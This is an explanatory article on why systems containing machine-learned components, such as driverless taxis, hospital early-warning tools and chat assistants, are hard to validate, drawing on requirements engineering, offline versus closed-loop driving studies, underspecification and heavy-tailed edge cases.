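# Validating whole systems that contain learned components: why the environment and user needs cannot be precisely characterised

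## What does it mean to validate a system with a learned component?

Validation means finding out whether a system does what its users, and the other people it affects, need from it in real use. Verification is narrower. It means checking that something meets its written specification, which states how it must behave precisely enough to test against. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reduces verification to the question of whether the engineers built the system correctly, and validation to whether they built the right system. A dosing calculator that applies its specified formula without error would pass verification, but it would fail validation if the formula suits adults and the ward treats children.

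Engineers drew this distinction long before machine learning became common in products. It is harder to act on now that many systems contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting to data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 248 studies of how engineers build and maintain such systems, more than two thirds of which had appeared since 2018.

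People often use "the AI" to mean three different things. The model is the fitted mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. The component is the model together with its data and the library code that trains and runs it. The system consists of all the learned components, ordinary software, hardware, operators and procedures that go into use together. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) is a textbook on what it takes to turn a working model into a working product.

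Validation concerns the whole system, of which the learned component is only one part. In a driverless taxi, one model may pick out pedestrians in camera images, but the system also includes the planning software, the brakes, the remote staff and the rules about when a car may go out. In a hospital early-warning tool, a model turns pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results into a risk score, and the system also includes the alert threshold, the screen that displays the alert and the procedure nurses then follow. A chat assistant combines a language model with filters, search tools and instructions from the company that runs it.

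### The argument behind every validation

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers who worked together at AT&T Bell Laboratories, gave the reasoning behind validation its usual form in the 1990s. Their best-known statement of it is "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), whose lesson Zave sums up by calling the environment "the only thing" that matters where requirements are concerned. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, sets out the same argument with three parts:

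- The requirement, R, is a condition that somebody wants to hold in the world once the system is in use.
- The environment assertion, E, is a statement about the surroundings that holds whatever the software does.
- The specification, S, states how the software must behave at the points where it touches the world.

The argument is then E, S ⊢ R, where ⊢ means "together logically entail". If the environment is as assumed and the software meets its specification, the requirement holds. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it to software students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

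E is necessary because requirements usually concern things that software cannot sense. In Jackson's example, the customer wants a lift car to stop at the floor. The software cannot read the car's position directly, but it receives a signal from a sensor at each floor and can switch the motor on and off. Two facts about the building relate the sensor and motor to the car's position. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises a further 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

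Jackson calls the thing to be built "the machine". In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) avoid the word "system" because some people use it to mean the computer and others use it to mean the computer, its users and everything around them. Where to draw the boundary is partly a choice. For example, meeting the requirement for a hospital's early-warning system depends on a nurse reaching the bed within ten minutes. If the hospital counts its nurses as part of the system, that condition belongs in the specification, and the hospital has to meet it through training and staffing. If it counts them as part of the environment, the condition is an assumption.

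### A specification met and a requirement missed

A false assumption can defeat the requirement while the software works perfectly. The standard teaching case is the landing of Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Reverse thrust redirects the engines' push to slow an aircraft on the ground, and it is dangerous in the air. Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, reduce the control problem to four statements:

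- Requirement: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- Specification: the software enables reverse thrust if and only if it receives pulses from the wheel sensors.
- First assumption: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- Second assumption: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The requirement follows from the two assumptions and the specification by substitution. But at Warsaw, the aircraft touched down very lightly on a wet runway, and the flight computer did not detect the touchdown. In the simplified case, the second assumption was false because the aircraft was moving along the runway without its wheels turning as expected. There were therefore no pulses, and reverse thrust stayed off, as the specification required. The aircraft overshot the runway and caught fire, and two people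 died. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, notes that several factors contributed to the real accident. In the simplified case, testing the software against its specification could not have exposed the problem, because the software behaved as specified.

Easterbrook uses the case to divide checking into four questions. Does the program meet its specification? Does meeting the specification guarantee that the requirement is met, if the assumptions hold? Did the engineers discover all the relevant requirements? Did they discover all the relevant facts about the environment? Easterbrook classes the first two as verification. If the documents are precise enough, these questions have objective answers that a computer could in principle find. The last two are validation, and they always involve someone's judgement about the world, so competent people may disagree. Testing the finished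 system with real users gives evidence on both validation questions, but only for the users and conditions in the trial. Easterbrook gives the example of a password lock that works well in an office but fails in a care home, where residents who forget their passwords share them.

Written in the same form, the three running examples might look like this:

| System | Requirement | Specification | Assumption about the environment |
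|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | The car carries passengers without hitting anyone | The car brakes for every person its sensors detect in its path | People in the road are visible to the sensors early enough for the car to stop |
| Early-warning tool | Deteriorating patients get treatment sooner | The tool sends an alert when the risk score passes a threshold | Deterioration shows up in the patient's record while treatment can still help |
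| Chat assistant | People get answers that are correct and safe for them to act on | Answers comply with the company's written policy | A person's message reveals what matters about their situation |

The assumptions must also hold once the system is in use. Jackson warns that a new system may change traffic patterns, or people's habits and skills, in ways that are very hard to predict, making an assertion false that was true when the engineers wrote it.

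### The same three parts in formal verification

Formal verification replaces test runs with mathematical proof, but it has the same structure. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of the environment, E; and the property to prove, Φ. The verification tool returns "yes", or "no" with a counterexample, a run in which the property fails. S here describes the system that the engineers have built, whereas Jackson uses S for the specification. If Φ is the requirement itself, a "yes" therefore answers Easterbrook's first two questions at once. The last two remain open, however powerful the proof tool, because the proof holds only for the E and Φ that somebody wrote down.

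Seshia and colleagues find all three inputs hard to supply for systems that learn. A large neural network is difficult to model, especially if it keeps learning in use. Engineers may not even be able to list the variables that an environment model of city traffic should contain. The paper also asks what the specified property would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, but gives no direct answer.

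One proposal is to specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is a precise property that doesn't mention any learned component. This helps because nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but the property captures only one need. A taxi that stopped in a live traffic lane whenever it was uncertain would satisfy it and be useless to passengers. Proving the property also still requires a model of the traffic.

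### "Stated and implied needs"

The international standard ISO/IEC 25000 defines software quality as the capability of a product to "satisfy stated and implied needs when used under specified conditions" (as reported in Felderer and Ramler, 2021, *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems*). Applying this definition requires knowledge of users' needs and the conditions of use, which the makers of a learned system may not have.

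Validating a system against "stated needs" requires people who can say what they want in terms an engineer can test. A hospital can ask for early warning of deterioration but may be unable to say how early, or how many false alarms its nurses will tolerate before they stop responding. For "implied needs", developers have to work out what nobody said. For example, a pharmacist and a twelve-year-old may type the same question about a painkiller into a chat assistant and need different answers.

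The phrase "specified conditions" implies that there is a list of the conditions of use. For automated vehicles, this list is called the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. The National Academies give the example of a car designed to drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. Such a car can use satellite positioning to determine whether it is on a freeway, but it needs computer vision to check for daylight, fog and rain. If the vision system is a learned component, it will sometimes be wrong, and the car may then operate outside its ODD without any sign of a problem. A general chat assistant has hardly any such list, because anyone can type anything into it.

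To apply the word "satisfy", we need a way to tell which output is correct for a given input. Testers call this the test oracle. In a collection of labelled photographs, the labels are the oracle. Felderer and Ramler observe that inputs in live use include values and combinations that nobody anticipated, and no one has prepared the correct answers for those. The early-warning tool has a further difficulty, because if an alert leads staff to treat a patient who then stays well, the record does not show whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

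### When data take the place of the specification

In conventional development, somebody who knows how the software should behave first writes it down, then programmers implement that specification and testers derive their cases from it. Felderer and Ramler point out that learning reverses this order. Engineers collect inputs with the desired outputs, and a training procedure fits a function that connects them. At the start, nobody knows whether an adequate connection exists.

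The data then serve as the specification. The National Academies describe them this way and add that such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of inputs, such as every camera image paired with every laser scan. Safety between the examples depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between known examples should receive an answer between theirs. Data can also specify things nobody intended. One image classifier for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

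The usual test would probably miss that fault. Engineers commonly split one collection of data into training and test sets, and if the bears stand in snow in both, a model that uses the shortcut will still score well. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) makes the dependence on data explicit by writing the task as D, M ⊨ P, meaning that model M has property P given data D. D includes both the available data and the unseen data the model will have to work on. Engineers must make assumptions about the unseen data, and Wing asks whether these would be the same assumptions used to build the model, which would make the reasoning circular. She suggests checking the description of the unseen data by separate statistical methods, or starting with a description small enough to inspect by hand and refining it step by step. Either method can expose a bad description, but neither can supply data from next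 year's patients.

In Jackson's terms, E now includes the claim that the streets, wards or conversations will produce data like those in the collection. If that claim is false, the system faces what engineers call distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test it and the data it receives in use. The National Academies give the example of medical imaging systems trained on data from a university hospital's patients and then used for military veterans or rural patients.

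Learning also changes what it means to meet a specification. Conventional testing treats every wrong output as a defect to repair. A component with 99% accuracy fails about once in a hundred runs, as Felderer and Ramler note, and its developers accept this. The specification is now an error rate, which depends on the mix of cases. A detector might miss one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 50 by night. On a test set in which 1% of the pedestrians appear at night, it would miss about 1.2 in 1,000. In a taxi that meets half its pedestrians at night, the same detector would miss 10.5 in 1,000, nearly nine times as many. Jackson wanted specifications that programmers could satisfy without knowing anything about the environment. An overall error rate cannot be such a specification, because programmers would need to know how often each condition occurs.

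### Two problems out of eight

In 2021 Felderer and Ramler listed eight challenges for assuring the quality of systems with learned components: opaque models; the lack of specifications and defined requirements; the need for validation data and test inputs; the definition of test oracles; measures of accuracy and correctness; properties such as robustness and efficiency; systems that adapt and learn in use; and dynamic, frequently changing environments. Missing specifications and changing environments matter most for validation because they undermine Jackson's argument. Without defined requirements, the argument has no settled conclusion R to derive, and in a changing environment its premise E may stop being true.

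Several of the other difficulties result from the missing specification. Testers normally use a specification to choose inputs and work out the expected outputs, so without one they are short of both test cases and oracles. Felderer and Ramler partly attribute even the trouble with opaque models to the missing specification. Testers have long been able to test software without looking inside it because they had a specification to compare it with.

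Felderer and Ramler discuss changing environments in less depth, mainly as a problem of testability, since engineers can neither control nor fully observe a complex environment. They suggest monitoring and tests in live use as remedies. A web shop can try two versions of its recommendations on real customers at little risk. But Felderer and Ramler concede that "testing in production" comes close to a contradiction in terms for a system that can injure people, because its developers need a strategy for removing defects before release. Testing a driverless taxi this way exposes the public to a car whose safety is still in question.

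## Why does a good model score not show that the system works?

Developers cannot try an unproven driverless taxi on the public, so they first run the model on stored examples that it did not see in training, compare each output with the recorded answer and average the results. This score measures the component's outputs one at a time, but the requirement is about what happens to a passenger or a patient, and the same score can accompany very different outcomes for them.

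### How wrong outputs become system failures

Some errors do more harm than others, but an overall accuracy score does not distinguish between them. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) gives an example specification for a model that tells pedestrians from vehicles. On fine days, when many people are about, the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles. On fine nights, it must recognise 85% of each. If a test set holds equal numbers of pedestrians and vehicles, a model that just meets either standard scores 85%. But a model that just meets the night standard mistakes 15% of pedestrians for vehicles, compared with 10% for a model that just meets the day standard.

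Errors also cluster in time. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. The car can still stop if the detector finds the person in at least one of ten successive frames, so the dangerous event is ten misses in a row. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability is 0.01 multiplied by itself ten times, or 10⁻²⁰. If the misses are fully dependent, so that a detector that misses the first frame misses all ten, the probability is 10⁻². Between these extremes, let q be the chance that a miss follows a miss. If q depends only on the previous frame, the probability is 0.01 × q⁹:

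| Chance that a miss follows a miss (q) | Probability of ten misses in a row | Expected cases in a million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ | practically none |
| 50% | 0.002% | 20 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 3,900 |
| 100% (fully dependent) | 1% | 10,000 |

The detector's score is 99% in every row. Real misses tend to come in runs, because a dark coat or a low sun changes little within a second. Testers need sequences of frames to estimate q, because a test set of separate photographs can't provide an estimate, however large it is.

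The rest of the system may then compensate for the errors or make them worse. Tracking software can carry a pedestrian's estimated position through two or three missed frames, and a laser scanner may detect someone the camera missed. But if the tracking software discards a person's earlier positions after every missed frame, it never collects enough of them to estimate a walking speed. The planning software may then treat someone stepping off the kerb as standing still.

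People respond to outputs too. A nurse who has answered ten false alarms may be slower to answer the eleventh, which may be real.

### Offline scores and closed-loop driving

Driving research has the most direct evidence on how well a model's score predicts what the system does. An offline, or open-loop, test compares a model's output on recorded camera images with what the human driver did, and the output never moves the car. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the output controls the car, and the car's new position determines the next image. A small steering error can therefore lead to a view of the road that no careful driver recorded.

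In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models and tested them on trips through a simulated town. Among the half with the lowest offline error, the correlation between average squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a strength of only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Two models had similar offline errors, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of its trips. The model that crashed had made a large mistake in a turn, but the mistake was too brief to affect its average error much.

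Codevilla and colleagues found that adding up steering errors over successive steps predicted driving no better than the plain absolute error did. They had expected it to do better, because a steady bias to one side ends in a crash, while errors that alternate between left and right may only make a car weave a little. Changing the test data helped more. The correlation with driving performance rose to 0.77 when the data included deliberate steering disturbances and pictures from two side-facing cameras, probably because the test then included views from a car pointing the wrong way.

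Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three steering models on the same 90 simulated scenarios, both offline and in closed loop, with the model steering the car. A model passed offline if its average steering error stayed below 2.5 degrees, and in closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. They matched the two thresholds by calculating that a 2.5-degree error takes a car at 30 km/h a metre off course in 2.7 seconds. The tests still disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60% of scenarios for the three models. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the model passed offline and failed in closed loop. In one case, the model's steering error was below one degree in every image, but the errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres off centre.

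Those steering models came from a 2016 competition, and researchers have since looked for offline measures that better predict driving performance. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of a later model in harder simulated traffic. The two measures that had done best in the 2018 study had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with a driving score that combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. A new measure, which gives errors more weight where the model is uncertain, had a correlation of 0.69.

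Checking a plan for safety seems to predict closed-loop driving better than measuring its distance from the human driver's path. NAVSIM, a widely used offline benchmark, takes a four-second plan made from one recorded moment and checks it for collisions, for leaving the road and for progress. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published offline scores with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive's 220 simulated routes. Distance from the human path did not predict closed-loop results across seven methods, but NAVSIM scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with them across eight.

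The comparison covered only eight methods, and the offline ranking still differed from the closed-loop ranking in places. The method with the best offline safety results came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for slow driving and running out of time. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found a strong correlation between closed-loop results and a two-stage offline test, whose second stage checks plans made from positions near the recorded path. For general models that process both images and language, *DriveHierarchy* (2026) reports weaker rank correlations with closed-loop driving, from 0.66 for basic scene recognition down to 0.42 for higher-level reasoning.

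Offline tests can also score a system too low. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they often penalise a valid manoeuvre because the recorded driver chose a different one.

A high rank correlation helps developers decide which model to work on, but it doesn't show whether the best model drives well enough, which they need to know to validate a taxi. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) used 269 turns at junctions from three simulators built from recordings of real streets. On NAVSIM, the plans of four leading models passed 86–95% of turns under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the same four models passed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%. Most failures had little to do with traffic, and only about a tenth were at-fault collisions with other vehicles.

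The models could plan a turn from where a human driver would have been. Inside junctions, one model's plan went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2–3% of frames when it started from the human driver's positions, and in 12% when it drove on from its own. Gao and colleagues also rotated the car by four degrees at the entrance to the junction. In the less favourable direction, this made the models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Correcting each plan for the car's heading error, typically by less than two degrees, fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while corrections of the same size in a random direction fixed three. This is good evidence that small heading errors cause many of the failures, though about half of the 71 turns still failed after the correction.

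Closed-loop scores are also averages and can hide the same kind of difference. On one of the three simulators, two models both scored 0.46 overall, but one passed 51% of the turns and the other 68%. Simulators can also help a model in ways that real streets would not. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) cites evidence that some models steer towards the navigation point the simulator supplies, and that this shortcut accounts for part of the improvement credited to better design.

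### Models with equal scores

Suppose a team trains the same model twice on the same data, changing only the random numbers that set its starting values, and both versions score 76%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such models can behave quite differently on new kinds of input. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out test data. The team can't use the test results to choose between these models, so it gets an arbitrary one.

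Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used in training. On ordinary test images their accuracies were almost identical, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. Pairs of models gave different answers for 16% of ordinary images and for 51% of images in a collection showing familiar objects in unusual settings.

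D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The versions performed similarly on the camera types in the training data, but their performance varied more on a new camera type. For two versions, the match between predicted risk and actual disease was nearly the same on each familiar camera type but markedly different on the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera could therefore get a good model or a poor one, and the supplier could not have told which from the original test.

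Underspecification is a different problem from the bear classifier's reliance on snow. The classifier's training data rewarded the shortcut, so any model trained on that data would probably learn it. With underspecification, the training procedure may be able to produce a sound model, but the score isn't enough to identify it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend separate tests for each behaviour the application requires, such as coping with an unfamiliar camera. Their experiments used models from 2020 or earlier, so the amount of variation in a current model would have to be measured afresh.

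A single model can also vary from one attempt to the next. If testers ask each question only once, a score of 97% might come from a model that always fails the same 3% of questions, or from one that fails every question 3% of the time. If they ask each question ten times, the first model answers 97% of the questions correctly every time, while the second does so for only 74%, if its errors are independent. Independent errors made the pedestrian detector almost perfect because it needed only one success in ten, but they are worse for a chat assistant that gives advice on medicine doses, which needs to be right for all ten people who ask.

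### The Thai eye clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. In the existing screening system, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take ten weeks. Google's model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), Raumviboonsuk, Chotcomwongse and colleagues had tested it on 25,326 images from the national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade.

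For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then watched nurses use the system in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed them. To keep the system accurate, Google had designed it to reject poor images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and thought many of the extra appointments were unnecessary. Slow internet connections also caused delays. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

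None of this would lower the model's accuracy on gradable images. The rejection rule helped to keep that figure high, to the patients' detriment. If a system rejects a fifth of images and is correct on 90% of the rest, it gives a correct result on the spot for only 72 images in 100. Whether the patient benefits then depends on the journey to the specialist, which no image test covers. At least one nurse had a good experience, however. Beede said she had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

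A larger trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured the system's accuracy in live use on 7,651 patients screened in Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, so the model also did well outside the laboratory. But retina specialists read every image as a safeguard, so the trial tested the system together with a second reader, whom an understaffed clinic might not have. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on an AI retinal screening study, accepts that the data support the model's robustness. However, it considers the effect on the delivery of care more valuable to know, and says important questions about that effect remain unanswered.

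### Components that affect one another

In many systems, one component uses another's output, and engineers adjust each component to the way the others behave at the time. Testing each one alone can therefore miss how they behave together. Suppose a hospital's early-warning tool sends an alert when a patient's risk score exceeds 0.7, because with the present model this produces about 20 alerts a day, as many as the nurses can handle. The developers then retrain the model. The new version ranks patients by risk more accurately, but its scores are generally lower, so only five patients a day score above 0.7. The ward gets fewer warnings from the better model until someone notices and resets the threshold.

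A 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google on the costs of maintaining machine-learning systems named this effect "changing anything changes everything". It can affect people who were never told of the change. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) mentions "undeclared consumers", other parts of an organisation that use a model's output without the knowledge of the team that maintains it. That team cannot test how an update affects software it doesn't know about. Underspecification makes this harder, because a retrained model with exactly the same score may still behave differently on the inputs that another component depends on.

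Engineers routinely meet these problems. For *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* (2022), Li, Guo and colleagues collected 87 survey responses from practitioners and interviewed seven senior staff. The two major problems they identified in running tests were entanglement among components and updates that make a model's performance worse.

In *Test Maintenance for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Berglund, Grube and colleagues studied Zenseact, a Swedish company that makes automated driving software. One group of teams there trains the object-detection models, and other teams build functions such as emergency braking on top of them. A braking test may check that the car brakes at a particular moment. After a model is retrained, the car may brake slightly earlier or later and fail the test, even though it may still meet its requirements. The testers then have to consult other teams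 to find out whether they have a dangerous fault or an outdated test. Berglund and colleagues recommend test oracles that accept a range of outputs. This should reduce false alarms, but somebody must decide how late the car may brake, and too wide a range would let real faults through.

One response is to specify and test only the system's end-to-end behaviour, so that an internal change matters only if it affects the result.

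### Why teams still test components

Component tests are fast enough to run after every change. By contrast, a single closed-loop scenario took Ul Haq and colleagues up to 20–30 minutes of computing, and their experiments took about 350 hours in total. Closed-loop results also vary from run to run, whereas offline tests on fixed data are almost perfectly repeatable.

The three steering models failed 76 offline tests, and in 74 of those cases the car also failed in closed loop. The other two were borderline and on short roads, and the researchers believe that the car would have drifted too far on a longer road. A team can therefore use offline tests to reject a bad model before running days of simulation.

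Component tests also help to locate faults. If a taxi hits a bollard in a simulator, engineers cannot tell from the collision alone whether the detector missed the bollard, the tracking software lost it or the brakes responded late. They can check the first possibility in minutes by replaying the recorded images through the detector. But developers cannot always test components in isolation. At Zenseact, much of the software that uses a model's output cannot run without the model.

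The case for using component tests is stronger than the case for more research on them. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) divides testing into three stages: the model alone, the integrated system, and the system after release. It reports a large literature on the first stage and limited work on the other two.

Engineers would save a great deal of money if they knew when a good offline result made the closed-loop test unnecessary. Ul Haq and colleagues looked at 32 features of their scenarios, including the weather, the type of road and the car's speed, for conditions under which the two tests agree. They found no rule that predicted agreement with a probability above 71%.

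## Why can the operating environment not be fully described?

Ul Haq and colleagues could describe every test scenario by 32 features because the scenarios came from a simulator, where each feature is a setting that somebody chose. A city street or a hospital ward has no such settings, so engineers who want to describe one have to decide what to include. Their description then becomes the premise E in Jackson's argument.

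A description of the operating environment can be pictured as a table with a column for each variable and a row for each situation the system may meet. A column may be missing because nobody thought of the variable. The engineers may have every column but not have worked out what the system must do for a certain combination of entries. A situation may involve a kind of thing that did not exist when they drew up the table. Even if the table were complete, most of the situations in it might be so rare that nobody has data on them.

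### Variables that nobody can list

Formal verification had some of its early successes with device drivers, the programs through which a computer controls a printer or a disk. Seshia and colleagues point out that a driver interacts with its environment through a well-defined interface. Engineers can therefore list every signal the hardware could send, even if they don't know which will come next, but they can't list everything that could happen in rush-hour traffic.

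A car's camera delivers a fixed number of pixels, each with a fixed range of values, so the car's interface is well defined in one sense. But this complete list of variables doesn't help engineers state the requirement, which is about people and collisions. To specify which images show somebody about to step off the kerb, they need variables such as posture, distance and direction of gaze, and they don't know what else that list should include.

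The variables they miss can be ordinary. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, recalls that a team he led found an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, where people wear yellow. An engineer listing the conditions for that system would probably have thought of rain long before coat colour.

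Other people are the hardest part of the environment to describe. Researchers have modelled human drivers as random processes and have used machine learning to infer drivers' goals from how they drive. Seshia and colleagues warn that the accuracy of such a learned model depends on the amount and quality of the data, and on features that a designer picks by hand. The model will lack any feature the designer overlooks.

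### Familiar things in new combinations

Koopman's best example uses only a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any serious training set will contain. In one scene, a pedestrian is resting a hand on a pole fixed in the ground. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. In the other scene, a construction worker is holding a loose pole. The car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to show "slow".

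The two scenes can look almost the same, and each clue that helps to tell them apart can mislead. A person holding the pole who wears a high-visibility jacket is probably a worker, but workers sometimes leave their jackets off. A nearby construction site is another clue, but it may be hidden round a corner. A detailed map would show the permanent signs, but maps contain mistakes, and some vehicles lack one for some places.

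Adding columns to the table does not solve this problem. Even a table with entries for people, poles, signs and whether somebody is touching the pole would not contain the rule that a hand-held sign remains in force until its holder changes it. Somebody has to know that rule and see that it applies. Koopman lists further cases involving the same red octagon: a paddle hanging at a crossing guard's side, which drivers should ignore, a sign folded back against a school bus, and a stop sign printed on a student's T-shirt.

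Many of these rules are local. In Pittsburgh, drivers turning left customarily go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green, a practice known as the "Pittsburgh Left". In some cities, people reserve parking spaces by putting chairs in the road. Conditions on the same street can also change within minutes. Where students run across heavy traffic just before university classes begin at nine, traffic conditions at 8:50 differ from those at 9:10.

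### New kinds of thing

Some things are missing from the description because they did not exist when the engineers wrote it. The National Academies use the term "open world" for a setting in which any system will meet novel objects, vehicles or diseases, even while it stays inside its operational design domain. For example, a car designed for "city streets in daylight" before shared electric scooters appeared would have met one without leaving its domain, because that description does not limit what people bring onto the streets.

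The National Academies conclude that a system in an open world must detect novelty and respond safely to it. They also conclude that its makers must have a process for collecting data on anything new, retraining the system and changing how the system behaves around it. The National Academies therefore expect engineers to keep revising the description of the operating environment for as long as the system is in use.

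### The heavy tail

Suppose that engineers could somehow list every kind of event. They would still need examples of each, and how many they could collect depends on how the rare events are distributed. The two imaginary cities below have unusual events equally often:

| | City with few kinds | City with very many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of unusual event | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | once in 1 million miles | once in 10 billion miles |
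| Frequency of all kinds together | once in 10,000 miles | once in 10,000 miles |
| Kinds seen in 10 million miles of driving | practically all 100 | about 1,000 |
| Share of later unusual events that are of an unseen kind | practically none | 99.9% |

In both cities, the cars record about 1,000 unusual events in 10 million miles. In the first city, the engineers have seen each kind of event about ten times and can train for it. In the second, even if they fix all 1,000 problems, the cars will still meet unfamiliar events almost as often as before. The second city has a heavy tail, meaning that very many kinds of event are each rare but together common enough to matter.

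Koopman compares the rare events to lottery prizes. A ticket for the American Powerball lottery has about a one in 292 million chance of winning the grand prize, so a million tickets have only about a 0.3% chance of including a winner. Someone who knew the lottery only from those tickets would almost certainly conclude that it has no grand prize. Severe crashes, which matter most, are rare in the same way.

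According to Koopman, the self-driving industry began by assuming that enough data would eventually capture every such case, and gave up the idea after spending tens of billions of dollars. The remaining goal is to capture enough of them that people will accept the risk from the rest. Koopman thinks that is "easily a decade away", if it can be done at all. This is an expert's judgement. Koopman doesn't count the kinds of event or give their frequencies, so real streets may lie anywhere between the two columns of the table.

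Engineers call such a situation an edge case. Koopman defines the term unusually, as anything the training data under-represent, however common it is in the world. Heavy parkas, for example, are an edge case for a system trained in summer. Developers therefore need a description of the world to compare with the training data, because asking people what they consider unusual will not identify a car's edge cases.

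### Why a deliberately broad model does not help

When engineers do not know exactly how a system's environment will behave, a standard way to verify the system is to use a model of the environment that allows more behaviours than the real one. Seshia and colleagues call such a model "over-approximate". Any property that holds for every behaviour in the model also holds for the real behaviours, because the model includes them all. For example, engineers verifying a device driver can allow the hardware to send any signal at any moment and may still get a proof.

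In a model of traffic, the same approach produces failures that no taxi could avoid. Suppose the model allows an oncoming lorry to swerve across the centre line at any moment. The taxi and the lorry are each travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h), and the lorry swerves when they are 15 metres apart. They meet half a second later, before any driver could get out of the way. The verification tool correctly returns "no", with the swerve as its counterexample. It can produce any number of similar counterexamples, and engineers have to search through them for a failure that the taxi could have avoided. Seshia and colleagues expect this approach to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

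The engineers could add a rule that oncoming vehicles keep to their lane. But real lorries sometimes cross the line, so the proof would apply to a world somewhat safer than the real one. The engineers could compromise by letting vehicles drift up to half a metre. To justify that figure, they would have to know how far real vehicles drift, and they adopted the broad model because they lacked this kind of knowledge.

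A broad model can also be too narrow, because it allows every value of the variables it contains but can't vary anything the engineers left out. If they left out standing water, the model will cover every possible way a lorry could cross the line, but never a flooded road. The engineers would then find thousands of failures that don't matter and get no warning of an important one caused by flooding.

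### An environment written down

Kuwajima and colleagues show what engineers might write if they specified the environment before collecting any data. Their example for a driverless car divides driving conditions by weather and time of day:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 40% | 30% |
| Rainy | 20% | 10% |

The percentages determine the mix of test data, so a team that wanted 10,000 test images would collect 1,000 of them on rainy nights. Each of the four cells also has its own accuracy targets, such as the 90% for recognising pedestrians on fine days.

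Writing the percentages down makes it possible to find out that they are wrong. If the fleet's records show that 25% of its driving takes place on rainy nights, and the engineers wrote down a different figure, they know that their test data do not match the conditions of use. A team that only splits one collection of data into training and test sets has no stated figure to check against the records.

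The example's four cells leave out many conditions and group together many others that differ. Snow, fog and dusk have no cell. Drizzle and a cloudburst both count as "rainy". A road still under water the morning after a storm counts as "fine, day", and so does a street where a school bus is letting children off.

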